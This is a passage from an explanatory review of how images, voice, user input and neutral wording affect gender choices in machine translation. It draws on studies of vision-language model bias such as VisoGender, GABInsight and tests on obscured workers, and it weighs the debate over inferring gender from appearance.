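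| Extra training with written reasoning | 49.6 | 86.2 | 50.0% |

The version that resolved the most ambiguities has the lowest BLEU score. A model can resolve an ambiguity correctly in words that differ from the reference translation, which lowers BLEU. COMET ranks the three versions correctly, but the last two score less than half a point apart, even though their shares of captions with every ambiguity resolved differ by 7.4 percentage points. Similarly, removing the image from Qwen3.5 lowered its COMET score by only 1.8 points, while the share of fully correct captions fell by 8.4 percentage points.

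Gender errors change few words, so these scores can easily miss them, and so can a judge without the picture. One remedy is to give the judge a description of the picture. In Li, Qiu and colleagues' test, a language model scores the translations and always receives a description that a person has checked, even when the translation model had only the text. It agreed with human judges 82 per cent of the time on whether a translation was acceptable, but it rejected only 56 per cent of the translations that people had rejected. It also can't use any detail that the description leaves out, such as a person's gender.

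## Where does visual evidence of gender fail?

A picture can correct a translation only if it shows the right person and the system matches that person to the right noun. The person's appearance must also give a clear cue to gender, and that cue must affect the word that marks gender. Any of these steps can fail. Nearly all the evidence comes from vision tests, in which a model chooses a pronoun, caption or label for a picture. Of the studies below, only those by Li and colleagues and by Fantinuoli tested translation. The vision tests can show where a model loses the cue, but not how many translations would be wrong as a result. Their gender labels mostly record the gender an observer perceives, which may differ from the person's own.

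### The picture shows someone else, or nobody

An article about a male surgeon may come with a photograph of a female patient. If the translation system takes the gender from the patient, the surgeon can become *la cirujana* in Spanish. In the closest translation test, by Li and colleagues, models given unrelated images chose the right pronoun less often than a text-only model. A system that detected that the surgeon was not pictured and ignored the photograph could avoid that loss of accuracy, but it would still fall back on its usual default gender.

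Pictures without people may do less harm. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) measured whether a model's internal representation of a picture was closer to male or female words, on a scale from −1 for male to 1 for female. Ten scenes without people averaged 0.001, close to neutral. In pictures of the same kitchen with a man or a woman in it, a male or female signal appeared at that person's position. The study did not test translation and used very few scenes without people, so some settings could still influence a translation.

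A generic noun causes a different problem, because it refers to no particular person. If a hospital advertises "We are looking for a nurse" beside a photograph of a female nurse, a system that follows the photograph would write *Buscamos una enfermera*, which seems to exclude men. Locating the nurse in the picture doesn't help, since the advertisement isn't about her. The system has to detect from the text that the noun is generic and then ignore the picture. None of these experiments tested generic nouns.

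### Several people are in the picture

When a picture shows a doctor and a patient, the system has to work out which is which. Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) tested this in *VisoGender* with 690 photographs covering 23 occupations. In 230 of them the person is alone, and a model has to choose "his" or "her" in a phrase such as "the doctor and her stethoscope". The other 460 show two people, and the phrase becomes "the doctor and her patient". This is a vision test, but a system translating the Turkish *doktor ve hastası* faces the same choice, since *hastası* can mean "his patient" or "her patient".

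| Model | One person | Two people, same gender | Two people, different genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | 79% | 36% |
| OpenCLIP (larger training set) | 96% | 77% | 44% |
| GIT | 96% | 97% | 48% |
| BLIP-2 | 92% | 93% | 60% |

CLIP and OpenCLIP score how well a whole sentence matches a picture. GIT and BLIP-2 write captions word by word, which is closer to how a translation system works. Random guessing would score 50 per cent in every column.

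If the doctor and the patient are both women, a model can confuse them and still choose "her". If one is a man and the other is a woman, confusing them produces the wrong pronoun, and only BLIP-2 did better than guessing in these cases. Figures calculated from the published gap suggest that CLIP often used the wrong person. It chose "her" for roughly 80 per cent of the men who appeared with a woman, but for only a little over half of the women who appeared with a man. Hall and colleagues think models like CLIP do worse because they compress everything into one summary, which blurs the differences between people.

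Newer models make fewer mistakes. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) used 256 of the two-person pictures. Qwen3-VL was wrong on 16.4 per cent of them and InternVL3.5 on 17.6 per cent, while BLIP-2 had been wrong on 24 per cent of the original set. These figures combine same-gender and mixed pairs. If half the pictures showed mixed pairs, and those were at least as hard as the others, Qwen3-VL's error rate on them was between 16 and 33 per cent.

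Stereotypes also affect which person a model picks. *GABInsight* (Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 CLIP-type models on about 5,500 AI-generated pictures of activities that people associate with one gender, such as repairing things. For each picture, the model chose between a caption in which a woman does the activity with a man present and one with the roles reversed.

When the person was alone, the models were right about 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the person's gender was the one expected for the activity. When a man and a woman were both present, average accuracy was above 60 per cent if the one doing the activity was of the expected gender and below 50 per cent if not. This 13.2-point difference is the best measure of the stereotype's effect. Adding a person of the expected gender to a picture of someone of the other gender doing the activity alone lowered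 accuracy by 33.2 points, but part of that drop comes from the extra difficulty of a scene with two people.

Some of this bias was present before the models received any picture. In the text part of each model, a neutral sentence about "a person" doing a stereotypical activity was closer to the version with the expected gender than to the version with the other gender for 59 to 100 per cent of the activities, depending on the model. Some models were also poor at recognising the activities, so they may have had little basis for deciding who was doing what.

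This failure could swap two people's genders in a translation. If a picture shows a female mechanic and a male customer, "The mechanic is repairing the car while the customer waits" should be translated with *la mecánica* and *el cliente*. A system that matches each noun to the expected gender would write *el mecánico* and *la clienta*. The mechanic's gender would be wrong, and the picture would have made the customer's wrong too.

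The most direct remedy is to locate the person the text refers to. If a system could find the mechanic and use only that part of the picture, it would have to judge the gender of only one person. BLIP-2's results suggest how much this might help, since it was right for 92 per cent of people on their own and 60 per cent in mixed pairs. But the system would need to find the mechanic from cues such as tools or position, because picking the man on the grounds that mechanics are usually men would reintroduce the same bias.

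People in other pictures can also interfere. Xiang and colleagues put up to eight worked examples before each question, and each example paired a picture with a sentence containing "his" or "her". The table shows Qwen3-VL's errors on two-person pictures.

| Examples before the question | Wrong about men | Wrong about women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 14.6% |
| Eight about men | 0.6% | 64.6% |
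| Eight about women | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| Four about each, alternating | 12.7% | 23.4% |

After eight examples about men, the model was wrong about nearly two thirds of the women. Much of this may have come from the pronouns in the examples rather than the pictures. Still, a system translating an illustrated staff brochure could have similar input if many pictures and sentences about men come before the first woman. Balanced examples kept the errors much lower, and the remaining gap between men and women was within the variation between runs.

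### The person's appearance is unclear

When a person's appearance is clear, most vision-language models assign the same gender as human labellers. Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, tested 22 open models on 5,000 pictures of individual adults, and average agreement with the labellers was at least 95 per cent in every model family. But real photographs often show people from behind, at a distance or in protective clothing.

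Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied such cases with 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations. They generated the pictures with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a person removed any with visible signs of gender. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then had to answer, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" There was no correct answer, so the test shows which gender each model defaults to.

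| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Labelled male, range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 100% |
| Chef | 26.4% | 100% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Cleaner | 86.4% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

The models mostly answered "male" even for jobs that women usually do. No majority-male occupation received a majority of "female" answers. When asked to explain its reasoning about a florist, one model wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job isn't specific to one gender, but it still guessed male.

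The researchers also looked for where the male answer arises. A vision-language model divides a picture into small patches and represents each one as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. For each patch, they found the 20 closest entries in a balanced list of male and female words and scored how far those entries leaned male or female. They averaged the scores for the 5 per cent of patches with the strongest associations.

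For firefighters and construction workers, the male signal lasted to the final layer. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, a female signal grew through the early and middle layers, then collapsed near the end and sometimes became male. The female signal for nurses and makeup artists was stronger, and it weakened but did not disappear. When the model received only the name of a typically female job, without a picture, the female signal grew stronger in the late layers, so the fading seems specific to images. The fading also occurred, more weakly, in a version of one model without instruction tuning.

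An experiment on Qwen2-VL suggests that this internal signal affects the answer. Researchers removed the numerical difference between female and male words from the picture's representation at layer 16. "Female" answers then fell from 65 to 30 per cent for nurses and from 60 to 40 per cent for preschool teachers, while firefighters stayed at zero. There were only 20 pictures per job, so the drop for nurses was seven pictures. Adding a female signal taken from pictures of women could turn a "male" answer into "female", but a random signal of the same size did not.

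However, the fading signal is not evidence about the person, because the pictures show no gender. The female signal for a florist must come from associations with flowers, aprons or colours. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal, and a pink hat roughly halved the male signal for a construction worker. A model could sensibly discard such associations, but the bias lies in discarding only the female ones.

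In a translation, an unclear picture would probably not correct the masculine default, so the florist in "The florist is tired" would usually be translated as a man. The picture might also introduce a masculine form that the text alone would not produce. Without a picture, many systems use the feminine for "nurse", but LLaVA, one of the four models, labelled 58 per cent of the obscured nurses male. The study didn't test translation, so how often this would happen is unknown.

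Locating the referent doesn't help when that person's gender isn't visible. In that case, it is better for the system not to infer a gender from the picture, but current models may need training to abstain. Girrbach and colleagues offered "unsure" as an answer to questions that a photograph can't settle, such as whether someone works well under pressure. On average, model families chose it for only 9 to 31 per cent of prompts.

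### The description leaves the gender out

If a system turns the picture into a caption before translating, the picture can help with gender only if the caption mentions it. In the same study of obscured workers, Marin-Llobet and colleagues also asked each model to "Describe what this person is doing". Three of the four models used "the person" or similar neutral wording almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA, described 80 per cent of the delivery drivers and 43 per cent of the florists as men.

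Neutral wording is accurate for these pictures, but it leaves a translation system with the same default it would use without a picture. LLaVA's descriptions would give the system a false cue.

Captions also sometimes omit gender when it is visible. Xiang and colleagues had models describe 2,130 photographs, each showing one person, with equal numbers of men and women. Idefics3, a model from 2024, mentioned gender for 65 per cent of the men and 82 per cent of the women. MiniCPM-o mentioned it for 89 per cent of the men and 94 per cent of the women.

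These omissions can harm women more, even though the captions mention women's gender more often. Suppose Idefics3's captions are always correct when they mention gender, and a translation system follows them but uses the masculine when a caption is neutral. The system then uses the right form for every man, including the 35 per cent with neutral captions, but the wrong form for the 18 per cent of women with neutral captions.

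In Fantinuoli's translation test, too, the captions did not always capture a person's gender or pass it on reliably. Asking the captioning model to include gender could recover many of these cues. But requiring an answer is risky, since most of the florists were labelled male when the question about obscured workers required one. A safer instruction would ask for the gender of a specific person, such as the florist, and allow "not visible" as an answer. This would combine finding the person the text refers to with the option to abstain, though these studies didn't test it.

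Some ways of reducing bias in captions could make translation harder. Xiang and colleagues found that replacing the photographs in the worked examples with AI-generated images reduced the gap in errors between men and women for three of four models. However, captions from most models also mentioned gender less often. Neutral captions are often preferable for readers, but they give a translation system fewer gender cues. The two automatic scores for caption quality barely changed when bias did, so a developer would have to count gender mentions separately.

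### The model has learned stereotypes

A model can recognise a person's gender and still associate it with certain jobs. Girrbach and colleagues removed pictures with visible clues to occupation, then asked models whether the person in each remaining picture would suit a given job. They counted a job as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between men and women. The jobs the models associated most with men included construction worker, carpenter and mechanic, while those they associated most with women included hairdresser, nurse and secretary.

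In three of the InternVL2 models, more than 80 per cent of the 40 occupations met this standard, compared with less than 40 per cent in most LLaVA-1.5 and MobileVLM models. Because the test used thousands of pictures and many wordings of each question, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

This test goes from a person's gender to a job, whereas a translation system starts with the job and has to choose a gender. In VisoGender, which is closer to translation, BLIP-2 was more often right about men in jobs that few women do, such as engineer, and about women in jobs where they are common. CLIP showed no such pattern. A translation model with BLIP-2's bias would be more likely to write *el ingeniero* for a female engineer, even if the photograph showed her.

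Stereotypes can also pass from one language to another. In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Persian. They measured how strongly the models associated pictures of men and women with descriptions such as "criminal" or "powerful". They conclude that a text encoder shared between languages carried English gender stereotypes into the genderless ones, and that models with more loosely connected encoders largely avoided this. The numbers in the paper's text and tables conflict, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

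The encoder in the shared-encoder model comes from the translation model NLLB-200, so a Turkish sentence with no gender cue can still have a gender association inside the model before the picture adds anything. If the picture model has learned the same association, the system counts it twice.

The reasons models give for their choices offer some examples of how stereotypes shape the reading of a picture. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) asked five open models to guess occupations from 420 cropped faces. One model cited the same detail, a smile, as a reason to label a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker. Another linked a pink shirt and hat to being a homemaker. These written reasons may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

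Training can weaken these associations, though usually with drawbacks. Girrbach and colleagues tried several methods on five models, including training them to give "yes" and "no" equal probability on questions that the picture couldn't answer, and adding an instruction not to judge people by appearance.

| Method | Occupations with significant bias | MMBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 0.60 |
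| Instruction in the prompt | 41% | 0.53 |
| Training small added components (LoRA) | 38% | 0.54 |
| Training the whole language model | 29% | 0.45 |
| Training only a prefix to the prompt | 15% | 0.24 |

The prefix reduced bias most but cut the MMBench score by more than half. The researchers recommend one of the two fuller kinds of training, although for occupations a simple instruction did nearly as well as LoRA. Results also varied between models. MCML's *See, Don't Assume* (2025), a summary from the Munich research centre involved in the study, reports that training nearly eliminated bias for skills and jobs. In the paper, that result comes from one model, InternVL2-8B, while the bias of LLaVA-1.5-13B increased.

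A translation system would need a different training goal. Equal probabilities make sense when a photograph can't answer the question, but they would be wrong for "The engineer is tired" beside a clear picture of the engineer. Balanced training for translation would show equal numbers of men and women in each occupation and reward the gendered form that matches the person in the picture. It would also need scenes with a man and a woman together, where either could be the engineer, because single portraits wouldn't teach the system to identify which person is the engineer.

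## What else can a system do, and should appearance decide?

Even a system that always picks out the right person in a picture can only infer that person's gender from appearance. Appearance is usually a better guide than a stereotype about someone's job, but the person's own statement of their gender is better still. A system can also avoid the choice by showing both gendered forms or by using neutral wording.

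### The dispute over appearance

Human translators already take gender from pictures. In Frank and colleagues' study, a professional changed the two baseball players from men to women after looking at the photograph, and most readers would call that a correction. A text-only system still has to give the Spanish noun a masculine or feminine form. It relies on patterns in its training data, so it may translate a female surgeon as *el cirujano* even when her photograph is next to the text.

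The objections to relying on appearance come mostly from research on automatic gender recognition, software that classifies people's gender from images, video or recordings. For *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism*, Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018) interviewed 13 transgender people about this software. The interviewees were overwhelmingly negative about it. They doubted that software could recognise something so subjective, and they worried about privacy and the harm of misgendering. Three non-binary interviewees said strangers never got their gender right. A system that learns from observers' labels would probably do no better for them.

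Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, examined 58 papers on gender recognition from 1995 to 2017 to see whether they assumed that there are only two genders, that a person's gender can't change, and that the body shows it. Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people* reports that more than 90 per cent of the papers treated gender as binary, more than 70 per cent treated it as unchangeable, and more than 80 per cent of those specifically about gender treated it as purely physical. A translation system with only two gender categories has no correct output for a non-binary person, even with a clear photograph.

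Defenders of visual cues can reply that translation is different. Keyes complains that most papers on gender recognition never explain what problem the technology solves, but a system translating into Spanish clearly needs a gender. The system doesn't have to store its guess, and it can abstain when the picture is unclear. Hamidi and colleagues asked about marketing, security and robots, so their interviewees weren't comparing a guess from a photograph with a guess from a job title.

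The comparison with human translators is weaker than it looks. Keyes cites sociological research in which people judged gender from posture, dress and voice, then justified their judgements by citing physical features. A translator who infers gender from a photograph is therefore also relying on perception, but can at least ask the client or rephrase the sentence.

The two methods also make mistakes about different people. Suppose an agency translates captions for 100 nurses, of whom 87 are women, 12 are men and one is non-binary. A system that always writes the feminine is right about 87 of them. A system that follows appearance and reads it correctly for 95 per cent of the men and women is right about 94. That is a clear improvement, but the total doesn't reflect who is affected by the remaining errors. Some will be people whom strangers regularly misgender, and they may meet the same error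 every time.

The people in a photograph have usually not consented to software classifying them, and permission to publish a picture isn't a statement of gender. Several of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees valued online spaces because they had more control there over how others saw them, and an automatic guess takes some of that control away.

These arguments support using appearance as a suggestion that the user can see and change, and never letting it override a stated gender. A wrong pronoun matters little in a private translation of a web page, but in a published biography or a medical letter it directly affects the person described.

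### Showing both forms

For "The nurse is tired", a system can display *La enfermera está cansada* and *El enfermero está cansado* and let the user choose. Google has done this for some Turkish sentences since 2018. Its first version produced the masculine and feminine translations separately. According to Johnson's *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (2020), they often differed in more than gender, so the system failed to show both for up to 40 per cent of eligible queries.

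The replacement system starts with an ordinary translation. If the source is neutral but the translation has a gender, a second model rewrites it in the other gender, turning "he is a doctor" into "she is a doctor". A final check confirms that nothing else has changed. To train the second model, Google swapped the pronouns in millions of English phrases. Some swaps are ambiguous ("her" can become "him" or "his"), so Google used a language model to pick the more natural version.

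Johnson measured how much the new method reduced the share of translations that added a gender missing from the source. The reduction rose from 60 to 95 per cent for Turkish, and was at least 90 per cent for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When the system showed two versions, it was right to do so 97 per cent of the time.

According to its help page in mid-2026, Google offered gender-specific translations of single words in several languages, but of short phrases and sentences in fewer. This limited coverage may explain why the two-sentence Finnish example about a doctor and a nurse still produced "he" and "she" in 2025. The help page describes only feminine and masculine versions, although Google wrote in 2018 that it was already thinking about non-binary gender. In English, the feminine version comes first because the labels are in alphabetical order.

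Two whole-sentence versions are also too few when a sentence mentions several people. "The secretary was angry with the boss" has four Spanish translations, and a system that makes everyone masculine or everyone feminine leaves out two of them. Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, fit all four into one translation with switchable parts:

(El secretario / La secretaria) estaba (enojado / enojada) con (el jefe / la jefa)

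The model links each pair of forms to an English word. The first two pairs belong to "secretary" and the third to "boss", so choosing a female secretary changes *enojado* to *enojada* but doesn't change the form for "boss". The method saves a lot of work in longer sentences. One sentence with six choices covers all 64 possible translations of the earlier example with six people.

Human translations rarely contain both masculine and feminine forms, so Garg and colleagues added them to ordinary training text automatically. One model finds the people whose gender is unspecified in the English sentence. Another rewrites the existing translation into two versions, one all-masculine and one all-feminine. The program then merges the two versions and links each difference to the person it describes.

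In the table, "found" is the share of ambiguous sentences for which the model offered alternatives, and "justified" is the share of its offers that were appropriate. The gender gap is the difference in BLEU between masculine and feminine translations. The last column gives BLEU on general text, where the researchers kept only the more probable form. Both arrows compare an ordinary model with the new one.

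| English to | Found | Justified | Gender gap | General BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 92.0% | 94.3% | 10.4 → 1.0 | 26.0 → 26.0 |
| German | 87.5% | 86.7% | 8.6 → 0.8 | 31.6 → 31.6 |
| French | 86.7% | 87.3% | 8.1 → 0.8 | 46.3 → 45.8 |
| Portuguese | 94.4% | 92.2% | 12.5 → 1.1 | 44.6 → 44.1 |
| Italian | 89.4% | 93.7% | 11.6 → 3.2 | 27.9 → 27.6 |
| Russian | 77.2% | 80.7% | 5.3 → 1.5 | 25.6 → 24.9 |

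General translation quality falls only slightly, by at most 0.7 points. The alternatives are less reliable than they appear from the first two columns. In Spanish, the model linked 92.5 per cent of the pairs to the right person, so a user who changes the boss's gender will occasionally change the secretary's adjective. Only about two thirds of the expected Spanish pairs appeared in the output, although some of the missing ones may have been replaced by acceptable synonyms. The method also covers only masculine and feminine forms.

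A large language model can produce both a masculine and a feminine translation without special training. Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, gave Llama 2 eight examples of English sentences with both translations. Against feminine references, its feminine translations scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than NLLB's single translations. On general text, where the two versions should be nearly identical, the feminine ones scored 1.4 points lower than the masculine. The model sometimes produced only one version, or none.

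ChatGPT did poorly on a similar task in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024). The prompt asked for every possible gendered Italian translation of 50 English sentences. ChatGPT got 16 sentences completely right, left out valid alternatives for half of the sentences, and gave wrongly gendered ones for 17. Every missing alternative was feminine. It also once translated "psychiatrist" as *ginecologo* (gynaecologist). Newer models may well do better, but asking for all the options doesn't guarantee that the user sees them.

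Offering both a feminine and a masculine translation also depends on a reader who can choose between them. A reader who doesn't know Spanish needs labels to tell them apart, and when a program translates thousands of product pages overnight, no one is there to choose.

### Writing neutrally

A system can also use neutral wording, which doesn't require the user to choose a gender. *La persona que trabaja en enfermería está cansada* means "the person who works in nursing is tired". The adjective *cansada* is feminine because *persona* is always feminine, so it doesn't show whether the nurse is a woman. But the sentence is longer and stiffer than the original, and few readers would want a whole novel in that style.

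Adjectives are easier to handle. Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Machine Translation Strategies in Practice*, looked for neutral translations of English adjectives by 21 systems into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. They found five strategies:

- an adjective with one form for everyone, such as Spanish *fuerte* ("strong") for "fit"
- the neuter gender, which exists in Czech and Icelandic but rarely applies to people
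- a different construction, such as *en forma* ("in shape")
- the English word, left untranslated
- a new or combined form, such as an ending written "o/a"

To test whether systems use these strategies when the gender is unknown, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical sentences in which only one reveals the person's gender. The stubborn person is a man in "'You're stubborn', I said to him", but could be of any gender in "'I'm stubborn', I said to him". A system that responds to the ambiguity should write neutrally more often in the second case.

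When the English did not show the gender, the share of neutral translations changed by no more than three percentage points for any system in any language. Most systems used more masculine forms instead. Spanish translations were neutral 39 per cent of the time on average even when the English showed the gender, mostly because the adjective had the same form for both genders.

Singular "they" had a little more effect. Claude 3.5's neutral share in Icelandic rose from 22 to 40 per cent, mainly because it used more combined endings. One other system responded in Icelandic and three did in Czech, each with a rise of about 7 or 8 percentage points. None responded in Spanish. This part of the test had only 176 ambiguous adjectives, so the smaller increases are uncertain.

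The systems seem to choose the adjective first and its gender afterwards. In one commercial system's Spanish translations, 36 per cent of adjectives were feminine when a stereotypically feminine adverb, such as "gently", described how the speaker said something, compared with 16 per cent without the adverb. The share of gender-neutral adjectives stayed at 36 per cent. A system that works this way will seldom respond to an unknown gender by choosing an adjective such as *fuerte*, which has the same form for men and women.

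The wording of a prompt can change how a system translates gender. Dawkins and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude 3.7 used the masculine when simply asked to translate, and gave masculine and feminine versions when told to consider gender. The models used gender-neutral wording only after a reminder that gender isn't binary. These were a few examples with 2025 models, so they show that the models can do this but not how reliably.

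Neutral wording can also remove information that the writer included. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) argues that a gender stated in the English should remain recoverable in the Hindi. Hindi has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and in the past tense many verbs agree with the object rather than the subject. "She ate bread" can therefore lose its only gender cue even when the translator isn't trying to be neutral. A neutral translation of "the nurse and her patients" avoids misgendering the nurse but omits that she is a woman.

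Neutral wording also differs from the forms some non-binary people use. One of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees goes by "ey/em" or "they/them". "Ey" is a neopronoun, a pronoun coined as an alternative to "he" and "she". Spanish has *elle* and the matching ending *-e*, which would give *Le enfermere está cansade*. Some readers will find these forms unfamiliar, and applying them to a nurse who uses *ella* would be another mistake. A photograph can't show which pronouns a person uses, so a system can use the right ones reliably only if someone states them.

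Dawkins and colleagues found that only four of the 21 systems used new forms, usually for fewer than 2 per cent of ambiguous adjectives. Nearly all of these forms combined the masculine and the feminine. The one exception was "@", which one system wrote in place of "o/a" in Spanish.

### Stating the gender, or asking for it

The user may already know the gender. Moryossef and colleagues gave it to the translation system by adding the words "She said:", but this specifies only the speaker's gender. Stafanovičs and colleagues attach gender to individual words, so a user could mark "nurse" as feminine and "doctor" as masculine in the same sentence.

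To train such a system, the researchers used a grammatical analyser to label each word of the existing translations as masculine, feminine, neuter or unknown. A word-alignment program then copied each label to the matching English word, and the system learned to translate from the words and labels together. During training, the researchers replaced some labels with "unknown" at random so that the system could still translate sentences without labels.

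They tested the systems on WinoMT with three sets of labels. Two came from AllenNLP's and Hugging Face's coreference programs, which link pronouns to people. The third was the test set's own answers, which are closest to what a well-informed user would supply. The table leaves out the Hugging Face labels, which gave lower accuracy than AllenNLP's in every language.

| English to | Accuracy without labels | Labels from AllenNLP | Correct labels |
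|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| French | 48.6% | 74.4% | 81.5% |
| Russian | 32.3% | 51.4% | 55.9% |
| Lithuanian | 38.0% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| Latvian | 27.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |

Correct labels raised accuracy by 15 to 33 points, far more than pictures did on AmbigCaps, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The Russian system still missed 44 per cent, although every person tested was correctly labelled. Some of these misses may come from WinoMT's scoring problems with Russian, but the systems clearly failed to use some labels, just as other systems fail to use pronouns and pictures.

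The method requires retraining, and somebody has to supply the labels. Stafanovičs and colleagues acknowledge that it does nothing for non-binary people. A user may also be wrong about someone else's gender but, unlike a translation system, can check with the person.

If nobody has supplied a gender, the system could ask, "Is the nurse a man or a woman, or should the translation be neutral?" Sánchez and colleagues mention earlier work that used repeated prompts to clarify ambiguities in a source sentence. In February, Sheets (2026), a Google product manager, announced an "ask" button in Google Translate, but with that button the user asks the questions.

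The main drawback of asking the user is the interruption, so a system should ask only when the gender is ambiguous. If it relied on Garg and colleagues' Spanish model to decide, about 6 per cent of its questions would be unnecessary and it would miss 8 per cent of the ambiguous sentences. That may be acceptable for one letter, but for a long report that mentions dozens of people, the user would need to answer once per person and the system would have to remember the answers.

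### Voice as a cue

A recording can help when the missing gender is the speaker's. MuST-SHE, a test set that Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues released in 2020, measures whether speech translation systems use the recording this way. It contains English sentences from TED talks, with Italian and French translations in which at least one word shows a person's gender. In one group, the gender is the speaker's and the English words don't show it, while in the other the sentence contains a cue. Each correct translation has a copy with the gendered words switched to the other gender, so a script can count right and wrong forms.

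Systems that translate directly from the audio did better on the speaker's gender than systems that first transcribe the speech, which discards the voice. Both kinds still favoured masculine forms. Telling a system the speaker's gender hasn't fully solved the problem. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) notes that earlier attempts with a single model stayed below 70 per cent accuracy for women. Its method uses a language model to correct the training translations to match the speaker's gender, then trains the speech system on them. That system can infer gender from the voice, accept a stated gender, or ignore the voice when choosing gender.

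HGAST, a tool developed by researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Indore, corrects finished translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, where verbs can show the speaker's gender. In Hindi, "I went" ends in *gaya* if a man is speaking and *gayi* if a woman is. According to Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026), the tool detects the speaker's gender from the voice, works out the matching verb form, substitutes it, and checks that the meaning and grammar are otherwise intact. The translation system needs no retraining.

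Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports accuracy for female speakers of up to 98.88 per cent in Hindi and 100 per cent in Marathi. A tool that made every verb feminine would also score 100 per cent for women, so these figures mean little without equally good results for men. The tool also depends on correctly identifying the speaker's gender from their voice. If it mistakes a woman's voice for a man's, it can replace a correct *gayi* with *gaya*.

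Voice raises the same objection as appearance. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, warn that speech translation can misgender people through assumptions about their voices as well as through masculine defaults. Two of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees said that people usually got their gender right in person but had misgendered them on the phone or in voice chat. An interpreting system with a camera and a microphone might therefore infer different genders for the same person. Consent is at least easier to obtain, because the speaker is often the user and can state a gender in the settings.

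### "The nurse is tired", option by option

Suppose the system's default for "nurse" is feminine, and the nurse in a clear photograph looks like a man. The unclear photograph shows someone from behind, in a mask and gown.

| Method | Clear picture | Unclear picture | No picture | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | *La enfermera está cansada* | The same | The same | Wrong for male nurses |
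| Picture decides | *El enfermero está cansado* | A guess, or the default | *La enfermera está cansada* | Perceived gender may be wrong |
| Both forms | Both | Both | Both | Someone has to choose |
| Neutral wording | *La persona que trabaja en enfermería está cansada* | The same | The same | Stiff, and hides a known gender |
| Stated gender | The form stated | The same | The same | Someone has to know it |
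| Question to the user | The form in the answer | The same | The same | Interrupts the user |
| Voice | No help unless the nurse is speaking | The same | The same | A voice can mislead too |

The picture changes the outcome only in the second row, but it can make two of the other methods more convenient. A system that shows both forms could put *El enfermero está cansado* first when the photograph is clear, and a system that asks the user could suggest "a man" as the answer. If the nurse is a woman, or uses *elle*, the user can correct the suggestion before anyone else reads it.

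The unclear photograph gives no good reason to choose either form, so the system should treat the sentence as if there were no picture. If a user is present, it can ask or show both versions. If nobody can check a caption before it is published, the neutral sentence is safest, though stiff. The choice is harder for automatic captions when the photograph is clear, because *el enfermero* reads better and will usually be right, but the neutral version can't misgender the nurse.
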